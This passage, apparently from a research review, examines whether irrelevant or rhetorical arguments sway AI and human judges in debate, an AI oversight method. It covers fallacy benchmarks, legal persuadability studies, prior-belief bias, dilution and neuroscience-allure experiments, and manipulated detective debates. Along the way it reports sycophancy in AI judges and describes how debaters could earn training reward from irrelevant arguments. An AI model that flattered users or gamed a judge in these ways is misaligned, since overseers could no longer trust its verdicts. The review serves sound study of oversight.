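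This is mildly good news about irrelevant arguments, but LoFa doesn't isolate irrelevance. The models that wrote the arguments worked from a mixture of true facts and invented ones that supported the wrong answer. The published red herrings about the Earth's crust bring up asteroids, the semiconductor industry and aliens, but they also include the invented fact that silicon makes up 90% of meteorites. A model that accepted the wrong answer may have been responding to that fact rather than to the irrelevant material. An argument that is mostly irrelevant also has less room for false evidence, which could be why red herrings did so badly.

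The appeals to authority have a similar problem. One published example quotes an invented geologist whose team found that silicon accounts for 62% of the crust. If she and her research were real, the finding would be strong and clearly relevant evidence. Shen and colleagues' definition covers fake experts as well as real ones speaking outside their field, so GPT-4's score of 67% doesn't show how far an irrelevant authority would persuade it.

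Llama 3.1 405B kept the right answer against 89% of red herrings but only 29% of equivocations. The published example of equivocation redefines "abundant" as existing on its own, or as being structurally necessary, to support the claim that oxygen isn't abundant. An argument like this might be a good answer to a different question, so it lacks external relevance. The published straw man, that weight is a misleading measure, is similar. Models may resist an obvious change of subject but miss a subtle change in the question. That is a guess based on one published example, and Shen and colleagues didn't test it.

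Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better overall, with the average score rising from 62% for the smallest to 77% for the largest, but their resistance to equivocation hardly improved. On one of the four sets of questions, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points.

The LoFa benchmark has no comparison with neutral text or with asking the question again three times, so some models might have changed their answers anyway. The models also read only one side, which was always wrong, and nobody pointed out the fallacy, which makes the setup more like a consultancy than a debate.

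### Arguments borrowed from another question

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) came closer to varying relevance alone. Five models answered 30 controversial questions after reading short, plain arguments for one side. In a control condition, they read arguments written for a different question. These were just as plain and made no deliberately false claims, so the main difference was their relevance to the question.

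With no arguments, Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 10% of the questions. Arguments that matched the question, listed in a single paragraph, raised this to 43%. With arguments borrowed from another question of the same class (historical, political or religious), the figure was 7%. In every setting, the three larger models answered yes at most 7 percentage points more often when given borrowed arguments than when given none.

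The two smallest models distinguished less between matching and borrowed arguments. When asked whether it agreed with a view, Mistral 7B said it did on 3% of questions with no arguments, 57% with matching arguments, 57% with arguments borrowed from the same class, and 3% with arguments borrowed from a different class. In this setting, arguments on a vaguely similar subject seem to have been enough to sway this model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same exact tie between matching and borrowed arguments in five other settings. So many exact ties are surprising even with only 30 questions, so the result needs repeating.

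The larger models evidently don't accept just any text that looks like an argument. This fits the finding by Cai and colleagues that borrowed explanations made judges stricter, but it has the same limit, because borrowed arguments are easy to spot. The models were also giving their own opinions rather than choosing between two sides.

### Emotional statements from defendants

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in controversial US criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Wu kept the facts of each case the same but varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement, including how emotional the statement was.

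Emotional appeals could backfire. Wu suggests that the simulated jurors may have taken them as evidence of guilt or inconsistency. Similarly, the average score fell slightly when Hwang and colleagues added pleas for pity to maths solutions.

A judge that punishes an emotional appeal is still influenced by it. If the defendant's distress has no bearing on what happened, it shouldn't count for or against them. It might have some bearing, because a defendant who pleads for sympathy instead of answering the evidence may not have a good answer. Wu also measured how severe the verdicts were, and some emotional material is relevant to severity. The experiment therefore varied emotion rather than relevance. The models playing jurors may also have been simulating how people would react.

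### How much depends on the advocate

The experiments above gave models only one side or a single statement. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* gives AI judges arguments from both sides of a legal dispute. Its 15 cases come from appeal courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one human judge dissented in each case, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer.

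GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then drew one argument for each side at random, always from different advocates, and showed the pair to 20 judges, some of which were the same model with a different amount of reasoning. Since every advocate was equally likely to get either side, a judge unaffected by the quality of the advocacy should have picked each advocate about half the time.

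For any two advocates, the researchers measured a judge's persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of contests between them. If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 75 of 100 contests, the judge scores 50/200 = 0.25, which is how far the winner's rate is above 50%.

Every judge was persuadable, with the stronger advocate in each pair winning 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. Part of the margin above 50% is an artefact, because the measure counts any imbalance as persuasion. With about 100 contests per pair, a judge choosing at random would still score about 0.04, which corresponds to a 54% win rate.

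The gap between the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, and the weakest was much larger. GPT-5.1 won 66% to 79% of these contests when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 itself, and 83% to 91% with the two DeepSeek judges.

A judge that follows the better advocate may be right to do so, because a good advocate may find the strongest relevant point. Low persuadability isn't always good, either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge, but it changed its verdict 58% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides, so it seems to have been poor at telling the arguments apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11% of cases, and GPT-5.1 in 14% to 17%. The order of the arguments has no legal significance, so even the best judges were responding to something irrelevant, although a few of these verdicts would probably have changed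 on a second reading with the order unchanged.

The researchers also tested one-sided persuasion by having each judge decide a case without seeing any arguments, then showing it GPT-5.1's argument for the side it had rejected. The larger closed models changed their decision 7% to 19% of the time, while GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning did so 82% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% to 18% of cases when given the argument alone, but in 55% to 66% when the prompt also included its own earlier answer and presented the argument as a user's response to it. The argument was equally relevant in both conditions. The researchers attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and note that a debate largely removes this problem because there is no single user to agree with.

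### Legal content or rhetoric?

The study tried to separate the content of the advocates' arguments from their style, though it didn't vary relevance. In one test, an advocate argued against a copy of itself. One copy received a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case, and the other received only the facts and the legal question. If the judges' decisions depended only on style, the summary shouldn't have helped.

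The summary helped slightly. The researchers ran this contest with two advocates and four judges, and the copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations. Its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the highest was statistically significant on its own. Winning all eight would be unlikely by chance if the contests were independent, but they all used the same 15 cases. The summary seemed to help GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, which makes sense if the weaker advocate was missing good points.

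Another test compared US and Irish cases. The researchers assumed that models have more knowledge of US law than of Irish law, and that this knowledge would help a judge recognise a strong legal argument. Consistent with this reasoning, persuadability was lower for the Irish cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. But there were only five cases from each jurisdiction, and the Irish disputes may have differed in other ways. The researchers conclude that legal content plays some role, but they can't say how large it is compared with rhetoric.

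They also asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same side of a case, and choose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, which neither graduate did.

AI judges may therefore respond to features that lawyers don't care about. The evidence for this is weak, because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than they would have by guessing. They also had to predict which argument would persuade a judge, rather than say which was better or more relevant.

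### Does it help to say more?

If judges reward the number of points an advocate makes, an advocate can gain by adding irrelevant ones. The legal study found mixed evidence on this. The side with more arguments won significantly more often with five of the 20 judges, including all four versions of Qwen3, where it won 55% to 59% of the time. It won significantly less often with three others, including two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, where it won 43% to 45% of the time.

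The number of arguments is confounded with which model wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.3 arguments per submission, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.5, the fewest of the four advocates. When Gemini preferred the side with fewer arguments, it may have been preferring its own writing. Also, nobody labelled the extra arguments as relevant or irrelevant, so a judge that rewarded them might have been responding to good points.

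The type of argument also seemed to matter. Submissions did better when their main argument was about the wording of the law than when it was about the law's purpose. The researchers treat this result cautiously because advocates may argue from purpose when the wording is against them. The argument labels are also unreliable, because the model that assigned them matched the human label for the main argument in only half of a 50-item sample.

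Older work found a clearer preference for length. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI debaters argue about short stories that the judge couldn't read. When they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, the longer arguments won more often with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether some of their apparent improvements in debating skill were only increases in length, so they imposed a strict word limit in the main experiment, which means it provides little evidence about padding.

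The researchers also tested letting debaters write freely. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate when they also saw the debaters' own words, and least accurate when they saw only those words. Adding free text to the quotations lowered accuracy because it made it easier to argue for the wrong answer.

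Verifying quotations mostly addresses truth. Debaters can't make up a verified quotation, but they can still choose one that has nothing to do with the question, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show what would happen if judges saw only relevant arguments. The gain does suggest that debaters arguing for the wrong answer, when limited to true quotations, found it hard to win with irrelevant material alone.

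Khan and colleagues also found that the judge became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, which is evidence against the worry that persuasion leads judges away from the truth. They made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and having a model select the most convincing one. With the best debaters, AI judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% when they answered without help. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

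Smaller judges have done worse in debates with fewer safeguards. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) found that open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could be persuaded to choose a forceful false answer over a factual one, often with high confidence. The study varied the truth and length of the arguments but not their relevance, and each side spoke only once.

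### Arguments for what the judge already believes

A judge may also reward an argument because the conclusion matches its prior beliefs. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, collected 27,756 arguments on matched opposing claims and had 15 models rate their persuasiveness from 1 to 7. Some of the arguments were bare assertions. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, though neither gives a reason and human raters gave both a 1.

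All 15 models favored claims that agreed with their training, even when Zahraei and colleagues told them to judge only the rhetoric. On average, a bare assertion of such a claim scored up to 3.4 points higher than its opposite. It could even score higher than a well-written argument for the other side.

When a model gave a bare assertion a score of 5 or more, in 88% of cases it acknowledged that the assertion lacked evidence, often explaining that the claim was generally accepted. In another 11% it cited a vague scientific consensus that the text didn't mention, and in 1% it invented specific studies.

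The 88% figure is the most worrying one for anyone hoping to fix judges by teaching them to spot irrelevant arguments, because these models had detected the weakness and it made little difference to the score. De Wynter and Yuan found a similar gap between models' scores for individual arguments and their verdicts on whole debates. A judge might correctly label a remark as irrelevant and still count it in favour of the side it already prefers.

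The models were right about bleach, so they may have been rating true claims as more persuasive, which isn't what they were asked to do but isn't alarming either. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues trained a small model on documents praising an invented man, Soriel Anvik. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. Because Anvik is imaginary, no facts about him could explain these score changes, so the training must have caused them. These examples are extreme, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points.

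The bias also appeared when models judged debates. Two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, and judges scored the one defending the true claim higher. For claims involving harmful stereotypes, the published score gaps range from 0.4 to 2.2 points. Asking judges for explicit reasoning sometimes widened the gap, in the most extreme case from 0.4 to 2.9 points.

Whether this is a fault depends on the judge's job. A judge that must pick the correct answer should use what it knows, and favouring the true side when the speeches are equally good is sensible. It becomes a problem when the judge's belief is wrong, or when developers use a debate to settle something the judge doesn't know. It is also a problem in training, because a debater on the favoured side can earn reward without giving a relevant reason. Zahraei and colleagues varied agreement with the judge, not relevance, so they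 don't show how much an irrelevant argument would gain from being on the favoured side.

### When the winning argument isn't the relevant one

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, more directly compared which arguments won with how relevant they were, although they rated relevance instead of varying it. They asked four AI debaters for their views on 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. The debaters then argued both for and against those views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

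All four debaters were more persuasive, and won more often, when arguing for what they believed. However, GPT-5-chat also compared individual arguments that the same debater had made for each side, without knowing which side the debater believed. It tended to prefer the arguments against the debater's own view, and rated them as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, though they acknowledge that this idea comes from research on human lying and may not apply to AI models. A simpler possibility is that the debaters and the judge tend to hold similar moral views, so a debater arguing for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's belief too. The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, regardless of who was arguing.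 A debater on the side the judge already favors could win with less relevant arguments, much as bare assertions won high scores from the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested.

The two results may also differ because they came from different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates and GPT-5-chat rated the arguments, so the results don't show a single judge rating one side as more relevant and then voting for the other. The study also defined relevance loosely, which may have favoured elaborate arguments that gave no reason to choose either side.

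A better test would use questions with known answers and have the same judge rate each argument's relevance and decide the debate. It would also need to control for who speaks last. Carro and colleagues found that when debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker, who had the last word, in every pairing but one.

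## Experiments with human judges

Irrelevant material sways both AI judges and people, but it doesn't always help the side that uses it. It can make a bad explanation more satisfying, but it can also make people give too little weight to good evidence. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from psychology experiments that didn't involve debate. One recent experiment gave people manipulated AI debates, and the manipulations worked, but few of them were irrelevant arguments.

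### Diluting good evidence

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) reported the dilution effect, in which useless details weaken the influence of useful ones. As Tetlock and Boettger (1989) describe it in *Accountability*, people drew strong conclusions about a student's grades from learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions moved back towards the average.

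Tetlock and Boettger ran their own version with 160 Berkeley undergraduates. They told participants to predict a grade average of 3.0, roughly the university's average, if they had no useful information. Participants who knew only how many hours the student studied predicted averages that differed from 3.0 by a mean of 0.575 points. Others also read that the student was honest and cheerful, sometimes played tennis, and had never dated anyone for more than two months. Their predictions differed by only 0.315 points, so the extra details removed almost half the effect of the study hours.

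The details would be relevant if ordinary-sounding students were more likely to have ordinary grades. To guard against this, Tetlock and Boettger used only details that at least 80% of a separate group rated as useless for predicting grades. Most people in another group also denied that the details pointed to an average student.

If the details were useless, each had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed the judge's estimate. In the bridge example, the inspection's ratio of 4.5 moved the judge from 50% to 82%, and the detail about the lamp posts should leave the estimate at 82%. A judge who takes the geometric mean of the two ratios instead of multiplying them gets √(4.5 × 1), or about 2.1, and ends up at 68%.

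Averaging is only one possible cause of dilution. Nisbett and his colleagues thought that people predict by resemblance. A student who studies three hours a week resembles their idea of a student with bad grades, and each unrelated detail weakens the resemblance. Peters and Rothbart conclude in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that the effect of irrelevant details depends on which ones the experimenter picks. Details that fit the stereotype can strengthen a prediction even though they have no predictive value.

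*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the rules of everyday conversation, which lead people to assume that whatever they hear is relevant.

Irrelevant details diluted people's predictions even more when they expected to justify them in a recorded interview. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, these people's predictions were 0.62 points from the average when they saw only the student's study hours, and 0.11 points from it when they also saw the irrelevant details. They seem to have worked harder to find meaning in those details. One decided that the student's cheerfulness showed superficiality and would hurt his grades, while another took his occasional sport as a sign of energy. They also responded more to extra information that was relevant, so accountability made them use more information of both kinds without making them better at telling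 which was relevant. Asking for reasons didn't help the AI judge that Hwang and colleagues tested either, though in that case it tended to inflate scores.

The effect may be much weaker than these results suggest. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, repeated the grade task with 796 people and found no dilution. They registered their plan in advance and used a much larger sample than Tetlock and Boettger, who had only 10 people in each condition. Dilution has also appeared in tasks about drawing marbles from bags, where the correct answer can be calculated, so it probably isn't limited to predicting grades, but it may not appear in a debate.

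If irrelevant arguments sway judges, they will help the side with the weaker case. A debater arguing that a bridge was unsafe could talk about lamp posts until the judge's confidence in the bridge's safety falls from 82% to 68%. That debater still loses, so the win rate doesn't change. But under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, the debater's score rises from about −2.5 to −1.6, so training on that score would encourage more irrelevant arguments.

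### Adding unearned support

The best-known evidence for the opposite effect comes from a 2008 experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues. They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was on a scale from −3 to +3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge," which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. There were four versions of each explanation:

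| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | People have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less | The same, plus a remark that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuits |
| **Bad** | People make more mistakes when judging what others know | The same, plus the same remark |

The bad explanation only restates the finding. The remark about brain scans doesn't fix this, because knowing where in the brain something happens doesn't explain why it happens. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that the neuroscience mostly restated the finding in other words. The neuroscience is topically relevant but lacks internal relevance, meaning that it gives no reason to accept the explanation.

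Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. But adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, "masking otherwise salient problems," according to the abstract, as quoted in The New Atlantis. It didn't raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

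The remark also made the explanations longer. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), a follow-up with 322 people, participants found explanations more satisfying if they were longer, and also if they mentioned neuroscience. Several other studies have found that length alone doesn't account for the effect of neuroscience. Pictures don't seem to be responsible either, since in an experiment described in the 2015 paper, irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings and adding a brain image made no further difference.

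This effect has held up better than dilution. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect on laypeople. The effect was weaker on mock jurors' verdicts and on how convincing people found a text than on how satisfying they found it. That is a reason for caution in applying the result to debate judges, because their task is to reach a verdict.

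Väth and colleagues also ran an online replication, in which 430 people with different levels of expertise each rated up to four explanations. People with less expertise again gave higher ratings to explanations that included neuroscience, but the researchers found no clear evidence that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones, which it had done in 2008.

People were also not very good at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, a small gap given that the bad ones explain nothing. Even some experts gave bad explanations two or three points. An AI judge that misses a circular argument may be no worse than many people.

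### When the two effects cancel out

Since 2008, one of the replication's authors has also run the experiment in a lecture for biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen, with the curse of knowledge as the only phenomenon explained. Each student rated one of the four versions of the explanation, this time on a scale from −2 to +2. Across 887 students, the neuroscience remark lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07.

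The remark therefore mainly hurt the good explanation. This looks like dilution, but the students may have had a better reason. The remark presents the frontal lobe as the cause of the effect, so it competes with the real explanation as well as adding to it. Results also varied a lot from year to year and stabilized only after about 400 students, and a single example can't show how irrelevant neuroscience affects judgments in general.

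Still, it shows how opposite effects can cancel out in experiments on debates. Suppose an irrelevant passage lowers a strong argument's score by 8 points and raises a weak one's by 8. If researchers add the passage to equal numbers of strong and weak arguments, the average shift toward the side with the passage is zero, and the judge appears unaffected even though the passage affects every debate. The passage would also reduce accuracy if the correct side usually had the stronger argument. Researchers should therefore report the shift separately for strong and weak arguments.

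### Jurors who hear evidence they should ignore

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it didn't eliminate the effect.

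Inadmissible evidence is often highly relevant, because courts exclude evidence not only for irrelevance but also because it is hearsay or because the police obtained it illegally. A recording from an illegal wiretap, for example, may be the best evidence in the case. If people are swayed by inadmissible evidence after a judge tells them to ignore it, that doesn't show that they can't ignore irrelevant material.

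In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) asked 1,432 people in the United States to act as jurors in a deliberately ambiguous theft case. Some learned that the defendant had a previous conviction, and others heard about a phone call that investigators had recorded without permission. The recorded call strongly increased guilty verdicts, but the previous conviction never increased them significantly, regardless of who mentioned it or how closely the old crime resembled the new one.

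The researchers had expected the conviction to have a strong effect, as the American rule against character evidence assumes. With about 90 people in each condition, the study could have missed a small effect. But the jurors in this study gave far more weight to the wiretap than to the defendant's record, which is roughly what a sensible judge of relevance would do.

Engel and colleagues then tried four ways to make people disregard the wiretap evidence. They told one group to ignore it. They asked a second group to neutralise its influence and warned them that this would be hard. They explained to a third group why using it would be unfair. They offered a fourth group a bonus for reaching the verdict that most people had reached without hearing it. These interventions reduced the effect of the evidence but didn't remove it.

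Some jurors may not have wanted to ignore the wiretap evidence. Earlier research that Engel and colleagues describe suggests some people care more about reaching the right verdict than about following the rules, so they use inadmissible evidence when they think it is relevant. A judge told to ignore an irrelevant argument doesn't face this conflict, because obeying the instruction also makes the verdict more accurate. Instructions might therefore work better against irrelevant arguments than against wiretaps, if the judge can tell which arguments are irrelevant.

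More elaborate instructions can help. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested a combination of four measures: making mock jurors suspicious of why they had heard the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to disregard it, having them commit to doing so, and having them write advice for future jurors. Those who received all four convicted less often than those who received only standard instructions. But the aim is to match the conviction rate of jurors who never heard the evidence, so a lower rate alone doesn't show success. If the measures pushed convictions below that rate, they would have replaced one bias with another.

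### Manipulated detective debates

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing irrelevant persuasion on human judges in a debate. They had AI models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. The side accusing the real thief, Fiona, could point to high-heel marks in the bedroom carpet, while the side accusing the Colonel could point to the large pockets in his baggy suit.

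Each debate had six turns. Both sides described the facts, then made their accusations, then replied. For each story, Liu and colleagues wrote one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68. In the manipulated debates, one side used one of four techniques in its accusation and reply. The correct side and the wrong side used each technique equally often.

The 369 participants each read one debate, without seeing the original story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit. They earned a small bonus if they were right. On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. (This is the shift toward the treated side, as defined earlier.)

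| Technique | What the debater did | Shift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added another relevant reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from the opening | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Jargon | Described the same evidence in legal or technical language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Fallacies | Used one of seven kinds of bad reasoning | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |

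None of the four had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only 72 to 76 people saw each one, so the lack of significance is weak evidence against any of them, and the data can't show which worked best. The overall effect is more convincing because all four estimates are in the same direction.

People were right about 51% of the time in both the ordinary and the manipulated debates, hardly better than guessing. The manipulations helped the correct side as often as the wrong one, so their effects on accuracy cancelled out. People who can barely tell which side is right may be easier to sway than judges who can see the answer, so the manipulations could shift judgments less in easier debates.

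### How much of this was irrelevant?

Verbosity, the manipulation with the largest estimated effect, added relevant content. Liu and colleagues describe verbosity as using more words than necessary, but their instructions told the debater to add a second reason that supported the accusation. In their example, a debater who has already mentioned muddy footprints adds that someone broke the latch on the rear gate and that a witness saw the suspect nearby. A judge who finds this case stronger is rightly responding to more evidence.

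The anchoring debaters also used relevant facts and simply made one of them unusually prominent. Jargon comes closer to irrelevance because it gives the judge no new reason to prefer a side, but it changes how a debater presents an argument rather than adding an irrelevant one.

Two of the seven fallacies, the straw man and the genetic fallacy (rejecting a claim because of where it came from), are usually fallacies of relevance. Four are faults of reasoning: hasty generalisation, false dilemma, circular reasoning, and treating an earlier event as the cause of a later one. The last, moral equivalence, treats a minor wrong as if it were a serious one, and its relevance depends on the point at issue. Liu and colleagues give no separate results for these seven, and only 76 people saw any of them.

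The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate of how far a mixture of rhetorical techniques and extra evidence can move people. Verbosity doesn't explain the whole effect, because the other three estimates still average 7.8 points. But the experiment doesn't show how much an irrelevant argument would sway people.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues also doesn't test debate's main protection against manipulation, which is the opponent's chance to respond. When they manipulated one side's speeches, they left the other side's exactly as they were in the ordinary debate. The opponent therefore answered the original accusation and could not object to the jargon or expose the fallacy. Yet they conclude that rhetoric can influence people even when the other side has a chance to respond.

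### Who spoke first, and who noticed

Side A, which always spoke first, won 70.8% of verdicts in the ordinary debates, 66.9% when it used a manipulation, and 49.7% when side B used one. Compared with the ordinary debates, side A gained nothing by manipulating, while side B gained 21 points.

One way to describe this is that the first speaker lost about 12.5 points when either side used a manipulation, and the side that used it also gained 8.6 points. The 12.5-point loss resembles dilution because it moved verdicts closer to an even split. But only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so the 70.8% figure may be too high by chance. Liu and colleagues estimate it at 61%, using a statistical model that assumes the manipulations help both sides equally.

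Speaking order mattered more than the manipulations did. People were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The AI judge in Carro and colleagues' debates instead favored the second speaker, though those debates had a different format and no correct answers.

Few people recognised the manipulations. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the technique. People who identified the side were less likely to vote for it (48%, compared with 63% of those who didn't). They weren't noticeably more accurate, though. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but people may also be more likely to call a side biased after voting against it. People who said they knew the technique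 well were no better at resisting it.

Liu and colleagues analysed the written reasons of 242 people. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Most of that difference came from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who focused on physical evidence chose correctly, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those 16 had focused on the Colonel's pockets. The pockets are relevant, because a thief needs somewhere to hide a necklace, but they are much weaker evidence than heel marks beside the bed. In the story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect people from the manipulations, since those who did so chose the manipulated side 69% of the time.

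### Debates selected for swaying AI judges

Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates with six AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They kept a debate only if it swayed at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and replaced the rest.

The selection rule makes it impossible to say whether people or AI models are more easily swayed. The six models' published verdicts work out to a shift of 25 points, almost three times the human figure, but the rule guaranteed a shift of at least 16.7 points. It required at least one of the six verdicts on every manipulated debate to move in the right direction and none to move in the wrong one. Even random verdicts would eventually have met the rule, because Liu and colleagues kept generating new versions until one passed.

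The selection also affects the human result, but nobody knows by how much. If people and models share the same weaknesses, choosing debates that swayed a model probably made the manipulations look more effective on people than they usually are. If their weaknesses differ, the selection may have discarded some of the debates that would have swayed people most. Liu and colleagues preregistered a test of whether human and AI judges differ, but dropped it because they considered it less central to the paper.

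## Direct comparisons of human and AI judges

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, was an early attempt to test people and AI models on the same kinds of altered answers. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, cite it as evidence that misinformation and cues of authority can sway both. Neither isolates the effect of irrelevance, because misinformation is false and an authority's approval can be real evidence. But using the same kinds of answers makes it possible to compare people and models directly, which is hard to do across separate experiments. Tetlock and Boettger asked students to predict grades, while Hwang and colleagues asked models to mark maths, so their results can't show whether irrelevant details sway people or models more.

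### Scoring debate speeches

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Noy Sternlicht and colleagues had 23 models score 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics. Fifteen people had already scored each speech from 1 to 5, based on how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech supporting the topic. Expert debaters had given 152 of the speeches. The rest came from older automated systems, some of which strung together arguments that people had written.

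The researchers tested whether a model could replace a human rater. They took pairs of people who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person in each pair with a model, and measured agreement again. Several models agreed with the remaining person about as well as the replaced person had, and Qwen 2.5 72B agreed more closely. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters agreed poorly, as did o3, one of the most advanced models in the test.

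The best judges also ranked the speeches much as people did on average, but they used the scale differently. Qwen 72B gave the expert debaters about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Either the people were generous to bad speeches or the models were harsh. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 people's scores may smooth out extremes. That would narrow the spread of scores for individual speeches, but it wouldn't change the average for a whole group, so it can't explain the gap.

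How widely a judge spreads its scores hardly matters if it only has to pick the better of two speeches. It matters more in training, when the score is the reward, because a wider spread increases the reward for whatever the judge favors.

An AI judge can also match people on one measure and not on another. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher κ with individual raters than the 70B version did, apparently because its use of the scale was more like theirs, but the 70B version ranked the speeches more as the raters did.

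The researchers then had the best judge from each of five model families score new speeches by GPT-4.1. All five preferred these to the experts' speeches. Nobody asked people to score the new speeches, so the preference could reflect a real difference in quality or a weakness of the judges. The experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's had neat paragraphs and a clear structure, so a judge's agreement with people about the earlier speeches is weak evidence that it would agree with them about the new ones.

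Each score combined relevance with style, factual accuracy and strength of argument, so a person and a model could both give a speech a 4 while disagreeing about how relevant its arguments were.

### Predicting a change of mind

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared models with people who had changed their minds on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly credit any reply that changes their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight models then played the poster and decided, one reply at a time, whether the reply had changed their view.

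The models did little better than guessing. Their agreement with the posters (κ) ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip, since half the replies had succeeded.

When GLM-4.7 erred, it usually rejected a reply that had persuaded the poster, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite usually accepted one that hadn't. The direction of the errors depended heavily on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, every model became harder to persuade. Gemini's false acceptances fell from 37.6% of all its judgments to 8.6%, but its false rejections rose from 8.0% to 38.2%, so its total error barely changed.

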